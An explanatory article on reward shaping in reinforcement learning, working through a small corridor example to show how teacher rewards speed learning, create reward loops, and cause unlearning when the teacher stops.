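# Teaching a reinforcement learner with hot and cold signals, and what happens when the teacher stops

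## Learning from reward, with and without a teacher

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right move. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. This can take a long time, because in many tasks the reward comes only at the end. A teacher, either a person or another program, can speed up learning by adding rewards along the way, much as children call out "warmer" or "colder" to someone looking for a hidden object.

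If a program's estimates of future reward include the teacher's rewards, those estimates become wrong when the teacher stops, and further learning can undo what the teacher taught. This happens only if the program stores estimates of future reward, includes the teacher's rewards in them, treats the teacher's silence as a reward of zero, and keeps learning. Each known remedy removes or weakens one of these four conditions.

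### The agent and its estimates

The learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each step the agent is in some state, which the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), informally describes as whatever information the agent has about its environment. The agent picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is always a single number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy.

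Rewards can express different goals. Sutton and Barto give the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 when its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. For a chess program, the natural rewards are 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end of the game.

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted. If the coming rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is

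r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step adds 1 to the return; one step later it adds 0.9, and one step after that 0.81. An agent with γ = 0 cares only about the next reward, and one with γ close to 1 looks far ahead. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. An agent that receives 1 on every step for ever has, at γ = 0.9, a return of exactly 10.

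The return equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step onwards. So an agent with a good guess of the return from the next state can judge the step it has just taken without waiting for the end of the task.

That guess is a value estimate, the agent's stored estimate of the return it can expect from a state, or from taking a particular action in a state. Q(s,a) is the usual notation for the estimate for action a in state s. Rewards come directly from the environment, but the agent has to learn values from experience, and it uses them to choose its actions. An action that brings no immediate reward may still be the best one available if it leads to large rewards later.

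### The Q-learning update

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the simplest ways to learn such estimates. After every step the agent applies one rule:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s',·) − Q(s,a)]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward it received, and s' (read "s prime") is the state it ended up in. The term max Q(s',·) is the largest estimate among the actions available in s'. The arrow means the result on the right replaces the old estimate on the left.

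The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the new value of the step minus the agent's earlier estimate, Q(s,a). The new value, r + γ max Q(s',·), is the reward received plus the discounted estimate of the best that can follow. If the step went better than estimated, the error is positive and the estimate rises; if it went worse, the estimate falls. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets the share of the error that the agent corrects at once, so with α = 0.1 the estimate moves a tenth of the way toward the new value. When the agent enters a terminal state, where the task ends, max Q(s',·) counts as zero because no further reward can follow.

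Because of the max, the rule credits a step with the best continuation, whatever the agent does next. The agent can therefore explore while its estimates approach those of the best policy. According to Sutton and Barto, the estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1 provided that the agent keeps updating every action in every state and the learning rate meets some technical requirements. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might never discover a better one. A common compromise is the ε-greedy rule, which Najar and Chetouani (2020) include in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε (epsilon).

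Two properties of this table matter when a teacher is involved. It holds one number for each action in each state, with no record of where that number came from. As Sutton and Barto point out, an agent that keeps only such a table, with no model of its environment, can revise an entry only by returning to that state and taking that action again, possibly many times.

### A corridor with two cells and a goal

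We can follow the numbers by hand in a very small task. A corridor consists of cell A, cell B and a goal G, from left to right. The agent moves one cell left or right on each step, but a wall to the left of A keeps it in A if it tries to move left from there. Entering G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one complete run through a task. Every other step gives a reward of 0, and γ = 0.9.

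Working backwards from the goal gives the correct values. Moving right in B gives an immediate reward of 1 and nothing afterwards, so it is worth 1. Moving right in A gives no reward but leads to B, where the best action is worth 1, so it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Moving left from either cell gives no reward and puts the agent in A, where the best action is worth 0.9, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

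| Cell | Value of moving right | Value of moving left |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 1 | 0.81 |

With these four numbers in its table, every prediction error is zero, so the agent has nothing left to learn. For example, the error for the step right from A is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0. The resulting policy is to go right everywhere.

The margins are narrow, though. In A, the correct move is worth only 0.09 more than the wrong one, because the agent can undo a wrong move in a step or two and the only penalty is the discount on the delayed reward. An error of 0.1 in a single estimate is therefore enough to make the agent choose the wrong move in A.

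### Why rare reward makes learning slow

Suppose all four estimates start at zero and the agent walks straight from A to G, with α = 0.5. The step from A to B changes nothing, because it gives no reward and the estimates in B are still zero. The step from B to G has a prediction error of 1, which raises the estimate for moving right in B to 0.5. The estimate for moving right in A first changes on the second trip. The estimates over the first four straight trips are as follows.

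| After trip | Right in A | Right in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.938 |

On straight trips, the reward's effect on the learner's estimates spreads back one cell per trip. In a corridor of 20 cells, the estimate at the far end would stay at zero until the twentieth trip. Sutton and Barto illustrate the same effect with Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, on a grid with a single rewarded square. After the first successful episode, the one-step version strengthened only the last action before the reward, while a ten-step version strengthened the last ten.

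Looking further back does not shorten the other delay, the time the agent takes to find the reward in the first place. An agent whose estimates are all zero has no reason to prefer one direction, so it moves at random. If it starts from A and chooses left or right with equal chance, it needs six steps on average to reach G, although the shortest route takes two. For a corridor of n cells the average is n(n + 1) steps, or 420 for 20 cells and 10,100 for 100. A corridor offers only two actions, and the search grows much faster when there are more. *Reinforcement-Driven Shaping of Sequence Learning*, a robotics paper, describes the combinatorial explosion that occurs when a robot can move from any basic behaviour to any other. Each behaviour also takes real time to finish.

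A glider experiment shows that learning from delayed reward can fail in a realistic task. Sutton and Barto report that Reddy, Celani, Sejnowski and Vergassola (2016) trained an agent to gain height in simulated rising air, in episodes of two and a half minutes with a decision every second. They first gave it a reward at the end of each episode for the height gained, a large penalty for touching the ground, and zero otherwise. The agent did not learn, even with eligibility traces, which pass credit back to earlier actions. After trying several reward signals, the researchers found that a reward on every step, computed from the vertical speed and acceleration of the wind, worked best. With it, learning settled within a few hundred episodes. They had changed the agent's reward and did not later remove the new one, so the experiment is evidence that frequent reward helps, but it doesn't show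 what happens when such rewards end.

### What sets a teacher's reward apart

The reward for entering G is a task reward. It comes from the environment and defines the task, so moving it to another cell would change the task. A teacher's reward is added to guide learning, and may come from a person pressing a button or a program that scores each move. An agent that collected plenty of teacher reward but never reached G would have failed the task.

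The two rewards also differ in how long they last. Entering G gives the agent a reward of 1 for as long as the task exists, whether or not anybody is watching. The teacher gives rewards to get the agent started, then withdraws them at some point, either all at once or gradually, while the agent keeps acting.

The agent need not see any of these differences. In the simplest arrangement, the program adds the teacher's reward to the task reward, and the sum replaces r in the Q-learning update. *Reward shaping*, a chapter of online course notes, gives the update in this form, adding to r a term F(s,s') that rewards the agent for moving from state s to state s'.

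Sutton and Barto object to putting this sort of guidance into the reward. They think designers should use the reward to state what they want achieved and put their knowledge of how to achieve it elsewhere, such as in the agent's starting policy or starting value estimates. Their example is a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and might find ways to capture them even if doing so loses the game. The objection is strongest when the extra reward is permanent. If a teacher stops rewarding captures, an agent that keeps learning can find out what wins games, but it may also lose the useful part of what the teacher taught it.

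### Where the word "shaping" comes from

Guiding a learner with a teacher's rewards along the way is called shaping, which researchers took from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner described in 1938 how to change a response by successive approximation, rewarding behaviour that comes closer and closer to the one wanted. According to Peterson (2004), in *A day of great illumination*, he first did this by hand in 1943, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis. He was working there on a wartime project with his students Keller Breland and Norman Guttman when they decided to teach a pigeon to bowl. Skinner disconnected the switch of the automatic feeder and worked it himself. The introduction to Peterson's *When B.F. Skinner Discovered Shaping* recounts that he rewarded the bird for looking at the ball, then for touching it, then for pecking it. Skinner wrote that the result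 "amazed us", in a passage reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2022).

The word "shaping" first appeared in print in Skinner's 1951 article "How to Teach Animals", according to Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping*. Skinner explained there how to teach a dog to hold its head high. The trainer picks a horizontal line on the far wall, rewards the dog whenever its head rises above that line, and moves to a higher line once it does so often. A writer from *LOOK* magazine doubted this and brought him a young Dalmatian named Agnes. Within twenty minutes Skinner had her "running up the wall". Peterson adds that Skinner was lucky with the breed, since Dalmatians tend to jump, and that the stripes he had taped up to judge her height may have served as targets for her.

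Robotics researchers adopted the term "shaping" in the 1990s. Dorigo and Colombetti (1994), in *Robot Shaping*, used reinforcement learning to train simulated and real robots towards a target behaviour fixed in advance. In their later book, *Robot shaping* (1998), they credit the word to experimental psychology. Their trainer was a program, which Cosma Shalizi's review of the book describes as alternately punishing and rewarding the robot. According to *Incremental Robot Shaping*, this arrangement is appealing because the trainer only has to score the behaviour with a single number, which is easier than supplying a correction at every step. Saksida, Raymond and Touretzky (1997), in *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning*, followed Skinner more closely by building successive approximation into a mobile robot, which learned several distinct tasks from one innate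 behaviour.

In reinforcement learning, "shaping" has mostly had the narrower meaning of speeding up learning with intermediate rewards. Najar and Chetouani trace this usage to papers from 1992, whereas Dorigo and Colombetti used the word for training in general. *Reward shaping* calls the intermediate rewards "fake" rewards, which only makes sense if there is also a real one. Skinner's pigeon had no second reward. Food from the feeder was its only reward for bowling, so once the food stopped, the bird had no reason to go on (psychologists call the decline that follows extinction). The agent in the corridor is better placed, because it still gets a reward of 1 at G after the teacher has gone.

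## What hot and cold signals tell the agent

A child who calls "hot" may mean that the searcher is close to the hidden object, that the last step went the right way, or just that the searcher is doing well. A programmer can turn any of these into a number and add it to the reward. The agent will then look for the behaviour that collects the most reward, and with some signals that means staying near the goal without ever reaching it.

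### Level, change and approval

A longer corridor might have 20 cells instead of two, numbered from the left, with the goal G to the right of cell 20. A level signal could be the agent's cell number divided by 20. A change signal could be +1 for a step towards G, −1 for a step away from it, and 0 when the agent bumps into the wall at the left end. An approval signal could be +1 for a move the teacher would have chosen and −1 for any other.

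| Move | Level | Change | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, from cell 1 to cell 2 | 0.10 | +1 | +1 |
| Left, into the wall in cell 1 | 0.05 | 0 | −1 |
| Left, from cell 20 to cell 19 | 0.95 | −1 | −1 |

The level is more than nine times as high after the mistake in cell 20 as after the correct move in cell 1. To judge a move from levels, the agent has to work out the change by comparing the levels before and after the move.

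Change and approval signals nearly always agree in a corridor. They disagree when the agent must first move away from the goal in order to reach it. Suppose G is locked and the key lies in cell 1. An agent in cell 10 without the key should go left. A teacher who measures the distance to G will call "colder" at each step left, while one who knows about the key will approve. Approval therefore needs a teacher who knows what to do, while a change signal needs only a measure of distance. Approval also works for actions that have no obvious direction, such as picking up a spoon.

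The level signal causes trouble as soon as it becomes a reward. An agent that shuttles between cells 20 and 19 receives 0.95, then 1, then 0.95 again, for as long as it likes. With γ = 0.9, the return from doing this, starting in cell 20, is

(0.95 + 0.9 × 1) / (1 − 0.9²) = 9.74

Even if the teacher gives 1 for arriving, on top of the task reward of 1, finishing is worth only 2, so the agent does better by shuttling back and forth and never finishing. If the signal is ten times weaker, shuttling is worth only 0.97. But at γ = 0.99, shuttling is worth 9.75 even with the weaker signal.

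With the change signal, the same shuttling earns −1, then +1, then −1 and so on, for a return of −0.53 from cell 20. The rewards cancel over a round trip, except for a small remainder due to discounting, which a theorem from 1999 shows how to remove. This cancellation depends on the teacher calling "colder" as reliably as "warmer". If the teacher only calls "warmer", shuttling earns 0, then 1, then 0 and so on, for a return of 4.74, which makes hovering worthwhile again. Approval has the same problem when the teacher praises good moves but ignores bad ones, because the agent can then earn reward by repeatedly making a mistake and correcting it.

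### How much a guided agent saves

An agent that already follows the signal gets from cell 1 to G in 20 steps, while random moves take 420 on average. An agent that has to learn from the signal averages 40 steps on its first trip and takes 20 on every later one, if it uses the Q-learning rule with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, starts with all estimates at zero, and chooses at random only between equal estimates. In each new cell, it has an even chance of moving right. If it moves left instead, the −1 pushes the estimate for that move below zero. The agent then returns, because it has already learned to go right in the previous cell, and this time it moves right. Each cell after the first therefore takes one step or three, or two on average. Cell 1 also takes two on average, because the agent keeps guessing there until it moves away from the wall.

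Without the teacher, the task reward's effect spreads back only one cell per trip, so the second trip takes 381 steps on average and the third 344. The first 20 trips take the unguided agent 3,270 steps in total on average. They take the guided agent 420, as many as the unguided agent needs for its first trip.

The teacher in this calculation never makes mistakes, and its labels take no time to collect. In robotics, labelling takes time, so researchers ask how many labels an agent needs. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) used relative feedback, which gives the direction in which the last action should have been different, such as "more to the left". This resembles a change signal, but it applies to the action and also points to a better one. They collected labels on random actions and trained a neural network to predict the correction for any action in any state. During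 every second training episode, the network adjusted the agent's proposed actions before the agent carried them out. The agent learned from the resulting experience using the task reward alone. The guidance ended after a fixed number of episodes.

One of the two tasks was a simplified game of billiards with three target balls, in which the agent received 1 for pocketing a ball and 0 otherwise. With 500 to 1,000 labels, it needed about a third fewer training steps than an unguided agent. Guidance learned from plain good-or-bad scores needed five times as many labels for the same reduction. In the other task, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk to a goal 5 to 15 metres away without collisions. Ordinary reinforcement learning was ineffective there, but 350 to 500 relative labels were enough to guide the robot's exploration. Demonstrations did better still in this task, with only 50 to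 100 labels.

Schiavi and colleagues used programs to produce the labels in these comparisons: an agent that had already learned the game for billiards, and a path planner for walking. People would make more mistakes and might tire before the 500th label, so the figures are probably closer to a best case than to what a human teacher would achieve.

A teacher may not have to press anything. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) took their signal from error-related potentials, patterns of brain activity that appear when a person notices a mistake. A neural network estimated the probability that the observer had perceived an error, and the reward, a form of approval, was 1 minus that probability. They added this reward to task rewards based on success and collisions while a simulated robot arm learned to pick up a can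 and put it down elsewhere without hitting four obstacles.

In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of trials with the decoded signal, 54% with a hand-designed reward for staying close to an ideal path, and none with task rewards alone. The spread in results was about as large as the averages. During training, Kim and colleagues replayed signals recorded from 12 people who had watched a different robot, so nobody was reacting to the arm itself. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from approval this noisy, but a live observer might get bored or start to expect the errors.

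Like a teacher who never calls "colder", the decoded reward can't fall below zero, so an arm that makes no visible mistake can collect it on every step without making progress. The arm still learned to finish the task some of the time, but other agents with rewards of this kind have not.

### Agents that keep collecting and never finish

The best-known case is *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to learn to balance a bicycle and ride it to a particular place. At first, the shaping reward rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal but did not penalize it for heading away. The agent learned to ride in circles because part of each circle took it towards the goal, which is the same problem as in the corridor with only "warmer" signals.

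Human teachers can create such loops unintentionally. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call them "positive circuits", meaning any sequence of actions that brings the agent back to where it started with more reward than punishment. They first examined records of 46 trainers who had taught agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more positive reward than negative, and one gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game gave more praise than punishment.

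Whether a positive circuit keeps the agent from its goal depends largely on the discount factor. A circuit that gives an average reward of 0.5 per step has a return of about 0.5/(1 − γ), which is 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 the return is infinite, so no reward for reaching the goal can exceed it. In the 20-cell corridor with a "warmer"-only teacher, finishing from cell 20 has a return of 2 at any discount factor, from the task reward and a final "warmer". Shuttling has a return of 1.37 at γ = 0.7 and 49.7 at γ = 0.99. The agent finishes if γ is below about 0.78 and otherwise shuttles forever.

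Knox and Stone tested this on agents that had no task reward and depended entirely on the trainer. People pressed one key for +1 and another for −1. A program called TAMER learned to predict these rewards, and the agent received the predictions as its reward. In their first experiment, they took 19 such prediction models from the earlier hill-driving sessions and trained a new agent on each, at discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. At γ = 1, all 19 agents failed to reach the top within the 400-step limit, which was the worst possible score. At γ = 0.99, 18 failed. All 19 agents received more predicted reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, even though they performed worse. The five agents that Knox and Stone watched at γ = 1 each kept repeating roughly the same circuit.

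At γ = 1, the agents drove well for a while and then quickly got worse, although the reward models had not changed. So an agent can unlearn a good behaviour through further learning, even while that behaviour is still rewarded, if it discovers something that earns more reward. However, the original trainers had taught agents that maximised only immediate reward, and they might have rewarded differently if they had seen an agent driving in circles.

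Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in which agents used the discount factor being tested while people trained them. Forty-two people used a web page to teach a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Training stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. Success fell as the discount factor γ rose. Success at γ = 0 differed significantly from success at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) and at γ = 0.9, but not at γ = 0.7.

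Some trainers adapted. At γ = 0.99 and above, most gave more punishment than reward, and one trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Even so, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive circuit, including half of the models from trainers who had mostly punished. With only 7 to 10 people at each discount factor, the exact success rates are uncertain. Knox and Stone warn in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, their shorter account of both experiments, that different key values, instructions or algorithms might lead to qualitatively different results.

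The agent can avoid the loops by ignoring future reward (γ = 0), but then it learns which moves to make without learning the goal they serve. Knox and Stone instead changed what happens at the goal. When the robot reached the water, they moved it back to the start and let it keep collecting reward, so the reward no longer stopped when it arrived. With 107 trainers, success was then about equally high at every discount factor below 1.

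The far-sighted agents had also learned more about the task. Knox and Stone blocked the best route just before the goal and tested the agents that had been trained successfully. At γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 still reached the goal, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. They also started the agents from each of ten cells off the best route, and 18 of the 19 agents at γ = 0.99 reached the goal from all ten. These agents may have seen more of the grid during training, which would explain some of the difference.

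Even this remedy depended on an algorithm that revised the value of every cell about 40 times per step. Most learners, including Q-learning, revise mainly the states they visit or can soon reach. When Knox and Stone used an algorithm with this local bias, robots took an average of 272 steps to first reach the water, compared with 93 under the earlier algorithm. They suspect that mostly positive reward makes familiar places look good, while the estimates for unvisited places stay at zero.

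The level signal creates the same trap in the corridor. If the agent's first move in cell 1 is into the wall, it receives 0.05, and its estimate for moving left rises above zero. The estimate for moving right is still zero, so the agent keeps bumping into the wall until a random move gets it out.

### How people teach, and when they stop

Learning algorithms usually assume that a reward refers to what the agent has just done. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested this assumption by asking 18 people to teach a virtual robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie was a Q-learning agent in a simulated kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. The teachers used the mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1, either for the whole situation or for a particular object they clicked on. All but one taught the task successfully.

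Many teachers used rewards to show Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the baking tray while it stood empty on the shelf, although baking a cake doesn't involve leaving it there. They apparently meant "pick this up". The algorithm couldn't distinguish this guidance from any other reward, so it could raise its estimate of the value of whatever Sophie had just done, such as turning towards the shelf or putting down the eggs.

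On average, 69.8% of the teachers' rewards were positive. Most teachers gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was doing much right. Several said they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may also have stopped using punishment because they felt ignored, since a Q-learning agent shows no immediate reaction to it.

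Most people still taught Sophie the task despite this generosity. Her discount factor was 0.75, which limited the value of repeating a loop of actions, and a disaster such as putting the eggs in the oven ended the attempt with a reward of −1. In Knox and Stone's grid, too, success at γ = 0.7 was not significantly lower than at γ = 0.

People gave feedback at an increasing rate during the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected them to give less as the novelty wore off. The average over a whole session was 0.77 rewards per action. In interviews, people said they became more active once they realised their feedback was helping. However, these were single sessions, and participants were paid between $5 and $10 depending on how well Sophie baked afterwards.

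Cobot, a software agent, received little feedback from its unpaid users. It operated in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people met to chat. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users to each other, starting a word game, or staying silent, and anyone present could reward or punish it. In five months it took 63,123 actions, and people rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, about one in twenty. Of the 254 people who took part, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer.

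Cobot's behaviour moved towards what its most active teachers wanted, even though its average reward fell over time, which is normally a sign that a reinforcement learner is failing. One of these teachers gave feedback on 594 actions and clearly preferred a word game called a roll call. Cobot learned to choose roll calls for her with a probability of 0.99. She and another committed teacher both gave less feedback as Cobot matched their preferences better.

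Cobot's designers thought satisfied users saw no need to keep rewarding it, but also noted that people in LambdaMOO value novelty and may have grown bored. The records can't fully separate these explanations. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues cite the Cobot work in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* as evidence that people stop giving positive rewards when an agent appears to have learned the task.

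Teachers also sometimes give no feedback while they are still paying attention. When Cederborg and colleagues asked 26 people to judge the moves of a Pac-Man player, they were silent 30% of the time on average, even though the game paused after every move to give them time.

Teachers often stop giving feedback without planning to or telling the agent. If they stop because they are satisfied, their rewards disappear first for the behaviour the agent has learned best. A Q-learning agent that treats silence as a reward of zero will then lower its value estimates for that behaviour.

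## Why the agent overestimates returns when the teacher stops

When the teacher goes silent, the first Q-learning correction lowers an estimate by the amount of the missing reward. The estimate's total error can be many times larger, because it includes all the praise the agent could expect from that point on.

### The first error equals the missing reward

Let h(s,a) be the average reward the teacher gives for action a in state s. A teacher who always praises a move with 1 has h = 1, and one who praises it every other time has h = 0.5. The agent adds this reward to the task reward r and learns until its estimates settle, so that the prediction error for every entry in its table averages zero. Each entry then satisfies

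Q(s,a) = average of [r + h(s,a) + γ max Q(s',·)]

When the teacher stops, h drops out of the new value of the step, but the table still contains it. The expected prediction error is therefore

average of [r + γ max Q(s',·)] − Q(s,a) = −h(s,a)

If the teacher used to praise a move with 1, the agent's first error on that move after the teacher stops is −1. A punishment of −1 would produce the same error in a settled agent that had never had a teacher, so the missing praise acts as punishment. For a move the teacher used to punish, the first error is positive, so the missing punishment acts as praise for a mistake.

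This result holds for the first correction of an entry, while the entries it depends on still have their settled values. Later errors also depend on how much those other entries have changed.

### How large the overestimate is

The return of an agent with a teacher is the sum of two returns, one from the task and one from the teacher. When the teacher leaves, the second return is pure overestimation. If the taught behaviour is also the best behaviour for the task, the estimate for a taught move is too high by

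h₁ + γh₂ + γ²h₃ + …

where h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on are the teacher's expected rewards for this step and the following ones. Steady praise of 1 per step in a task without an end adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The first error is −1 in both cases, so it gives no hint of how much correction is still to come.

An equivalence in Müller and Kudenko's *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leads to the same figures. Adding a constant c to every reward has the same effect as shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1), which in turn has the same effect as shifting the agent's starting estimates by that amount. For c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the shift is −10. An agent that begins to receive steady praise is therefore like one whose estimates start 10 too low, and an agent that loses it is like one whose estimates start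 10 too high. The equivalence does not hold for states where an episode ends, because no praise can follow them, so the overestimate is smaller in short tasks.

### The corridor after the teacher stops

The two-cell corridor shows how these errors affect behaviour. The teacher gives +1 for every move right and −1 for every move left, even if the agent bumps into the wall in A. Entering G still gives a task reward of 1. The figures below come from applying the Q-learning rule by hand with γ = 0.9, not from a published experiment.

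With the teacher present, the agent's estimated return for moving right settles at 1 + 1 = 2 in B and 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 in A. Moving left from either cell leads to A, so the estimate for moving left settles at −1 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 1.52 in both.

| Move | Correct value | Settled with the teacher | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in A | 0.9 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Right in B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Left in A or B | 0.81 | 1.52 | 0.71 |

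The agent overrates even the moves that the teacher punished, because it could expect praise for walking back. It still ranks the moves correctly, and by wider margins than before. In A, the correct move now leads by 1.28 instead of 0.09.

Suppose the teacher stops abruptly and the agent keeps learning with α = 0.5, always taking the move with the highest estimate. On its next trip, the agent makes no mistakes and collects the full task reward, but its estimates still fall. The step right from A has an error of 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 2.8 = −1, which lowers the estimate for that move to 2.3. The step right from B into G has an error of 1 − 2 = −1, which lowers the estimate for that move to 1.5. In B, the estimate for moving right is now below the estimate for moving left, which is still 1.52.

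The second trip takes nine steps instead of two.

| Step | Move | New value of the step | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right from A | 1.368 | 2.3 | 1.834 |
| 2 | Left from B | 1.651 | 1.52 | 1.585 |
| 3 | Right from A | 1.427 | 1.834 | 1.630 |
| 4 | Left from B | 1.467 | 1.585 | 1.526 |
| 5 | Right from A | 1.374 | 1.630 | 1.502 |
| 6 | Left from B | 1.368 | 1.526 | 1.447 |
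| 7 | Left from A, into the wall | 1.368 | 1.52 | 1.444 |
| 8 | Right from A | 1.35 | 1.502 | 1.426 |
| 9 | Right from B, into G | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

At step 2 the agent turns back from B to A, just before the goal, and its estimate for that move goes up. This is the only positive prediction error of the trip. It occurs because the best estimate at A is 1.834, most of which is left over from praise the teacher no longer gives. Moving right from B is the correct move, but its estimate gets no such increase because the episode ends there.

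The third trip takes 12 steps, and the next four take 6, 5, 3 and 5. After three direct trips, the agent bumps into the wall once more on the eleventh, then always takes the shortest route. The teacher's withdrawal adds 29 steps in total.

A lower learning rate delays the failure. With α = 0.1, the estimate for moving right in B falls so slowly that the agent makes seven perfect trips before turning back on the eighth. Anyone who tested it only on the first few trips would conclude that it had kept what it learned.

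The size of the teacher's reward matters more. If the teacher gives +h and −h instead of +1 and −1, the estimate for moving left settles at 0.81 + 0.71h, while the estimates for moving right never fall below their correct values of 0.9 and 1. An agent that always takes the highest-rated move never chooses the wrong move if h is below about 0.127, because the inflated estimate for moving left stays under 0.9. In the corridor of 20 cells, the limit is about 0.002, because the correct values at the far end are so small that moving right in cell 1 is worth only 0.0135 more than moving left.

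A teacher who only punishes mistakes causes no unlearning in the corridor. If the teacher gives −1 for moving left and nothing for moving right, the estimates for moving right settle at their correct values and those for moving left settle at −0.19. When the punishment ends, the agent's normal route produces no prediction errors. If the agent randomly moves left, its estimate for that move rises, but no higher than 0.81. Few human teachers work like this, though, since most give more praise than punishment.

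### Four conditions, tested one at a time

Unlearning happens only if the agent stores estimates of return, those estimates include the teacher's rewards, the agent treats silence as a reward of zero, and it keeps learning after the teacher stops. In the corridor, with the teacher's rewards set back to +1 and −1, removing any one of these conditions prevents unlearning.

Continued learning is the easiest of these to remove. If α is set to zero when the teacher stops, all four estimates stay wrong, but their order stays right and the agent takes two steps on every trip. Overestimation alone does no harm here. However, the agent can no longer adapt if, say, somebody moves the goal.

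The agent could instead keep one table for the return from the task and another for the return from the teacher, and choose its moves by their sum. When the teacher leaves, the agent drops the teacher's table. If the task table has settled, it contains 0.9 for moving right in A and 1 for moving right in B, and needs no correction. But its accuracy depends on the agent's experience of the task. After a single guided trip with α = 0.5, it contains 0.5 for moving right in B and zero everywhere else.

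When the teacher stops, the agent can also use predictions from a learned model of the teacher's rewards, like TAMER's, instead of treating silence as zero. If the predictions are accurate, the sums of rewards stay the same and every prediction error remains zero. The agent then keeps pursuing both the task reward and the teacher's rewards, including any the teacher gave by mistake.

Some agents avoid this problem by storing no estimates of return. They keep only a policy and make each move more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. After the teacher stops, the straight trip from A brings a return of 0.9 instead of 2.8, but 0.9 is still positive, so it still strengthens the move. Such agents usually learn more steadily if they first subtract the return they expected, but this brings the problem back. If the agent still expects 2.8, a return of 0.9 counts as −1.9 and weakens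 the correct move.

The four conditions make unlearning possible but not certain. An agent taught with rewards of 0.1 meets all of them and still walks straight to G.

### When the agent recovers

The agent in the corridor recovers without any random exploration because all its estimates are too high. Each time it chooses an overrated move, the result is worse than estimated and the estimate falls, until the right move has the highest estimate again. Meanwhile, the task reward keeps the estimate for entering G from falling below 1.

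Estimates that are too low don't correct themselves in this way. If the teacher punished a good move by mistake, the move's estimated return stays low after the teacher stops, and an agent that always takes the highest-rated move may never try it again. To correct the estimate, the agent then has to choose some moves at random.

Where task reward is rare, overestimates can take a long time to disappear. Consider an agent that repeats one action, stays in the same state and used to receive praise worth 1 each time. At γ = 0.9, its estimate is 10. When the praise stops, the new value of the step is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so a correction with α = 0.5 lowers the estimate only to 9.5. The estimate takes 45 corrections to fall below 1. At γ = 0.99, it starts at 100, loses half a percent with each correction, and takes 919 corrections to fall below 1. The estimate falls slowly because each correction relies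 on an estimate that is also too high.

A grid experiment by Müller and Kudenko suggests how much overestimates can slow learning in a larger task. Their agent had to cross a 25 by 25 grid from one corner to the opposite corner, with a reward only at the goal. They added shaping rewards computed from the correct values, so that the best move in every square had a correct value of exactly zero. When all estimates started at zero, the agent quickly learned the route. When they started at 1, it had not settled after 100,000 steps, even with perfect guidance. Müller and Kudenko were studying starting values, not withdrawal, but an agent that has just lost its teacher has similarly inflated estimates. Its overestimates differ from state to state, however, so it might not need as long.

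Systems that store the policy separately from the estimates have a further delay, because the policy still has to change back after the estimates are right. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) measures this delay in a task with one state and two actions. It gives the learner a number of updates that favour the wrong action, then counts how many opposite updates the learner needs to return to its original preference. The policy gradient, the standard way of adjusting a policy, is slow to recover, and the delay grows geometrically when bad values in one state depend on bad values in the next.

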